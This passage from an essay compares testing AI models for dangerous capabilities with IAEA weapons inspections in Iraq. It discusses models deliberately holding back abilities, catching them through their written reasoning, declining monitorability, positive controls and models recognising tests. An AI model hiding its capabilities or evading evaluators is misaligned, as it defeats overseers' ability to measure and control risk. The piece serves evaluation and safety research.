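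Testers might catch a model holding back by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers, but this may not stay reliable for long. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a technical report for AISI, found that many of the properties that let overseers catch a misbehaving model were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. The report is about overseeing models in use, not measuring capabilities, but both depend on being able to see what a model is doing.

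### How far the comparison with Iraq goes

In some ways, AI testers are much better off than the inspectors in Iraq were. They can run a model thousands of times from exactly the same starting point. If the model keeps no memory between runs, its behavior can't be changed by earlier tests, whereas Iraq's government saw every inspection and could prepare for the next one.

Testers can also measure their chance of detection, which the IAEA never could for hidden sites. They can try their method on a model known to have the dangerous ability and see how often it reveals that ability. Kaur calls this a positive control and notes that developers often build such models but almost never publish the detection rate. In one of Kaur's illustrations, an expert team's campaign exposes a dangerous model 90% of the time and wrongly flags a safe one 10% of the time. If the team finds nothing, the odds that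 the model is dangerous fall by a factor of nine. Thousands of standard prompts might reduce the odds by less when the failure is rare.

But the hundreds of questions the team asks within a campaign count as only one trial, because each depends on the answers before it. A positive control can also mislead, because the measured rate will be too high if the real model tries to hide its ability and the reference model does not.

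Weapons inspectors in Iraq had no real equivalent to examining a model's internals. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) mentions in a footnote that a developer could in theory use an understanding of how a system works, rather than tests, to argue that it lacks a capability. Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2 shows that researchers can already extract some relevant information this way. But recognizing signs that a model thinks it is being tested is far easier than showing that it lacks a skill entirely, and developers still depend mainly on tests.

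In other respects Iraq was the easier case, because inspectors could look for enriched uranium or plutonium, scarce materials that they could weigh. No such substance marks the point at which a model becomes dangerous. Computing power is the closest equivalent, since the largest models take enormous numbers of chips to train, but Barnett and Thiergart point out that better algorithms can produce a more capable model from the same amount of computing.

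A dangerous capability is also more a matter of degree than a weapons program is. A model may succeed once in ten attempts or once in ten thousand, and it may succeed for an expert but not for a beginner. A developer who reports that a model "cannot" do something has to specify how rarely it succeeds, for which users and with what tools before anyone can check the claim.

Finding one part of a weapons program could expose the whole program, but showing that a model can do one step of an attack does not show that it can do the rest. If the model reliably fails at an essential step that its users could not do themselves, they probably cannot carry out the attack. Testers can therefore base a claim of inability on a single well-tested weakness, but only if the step is essential.

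Most importantly, a model can become more capable after the test. Iraq's factories were decaying in 2003, and rebuilding an enrichment plant would have taken years and left traces. In the buffer overflow test, new software around an unchanged model was enough to raise the result from 5% to 71%. *Safety Cases* (2024) recommends a large margin of safety, so that a model falls well short of the dangerous level even if later tools improve it. Its example is GPT-2, a 2019 model too weak for any plausible improvement to make it catastrophic. Current models have much smaller margins, and some have none.

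The IAEA's practice of dating its findings is thus even more useful for AI, but a developer also needs to record which version it tested and with what equipment, and to test again when either changes.
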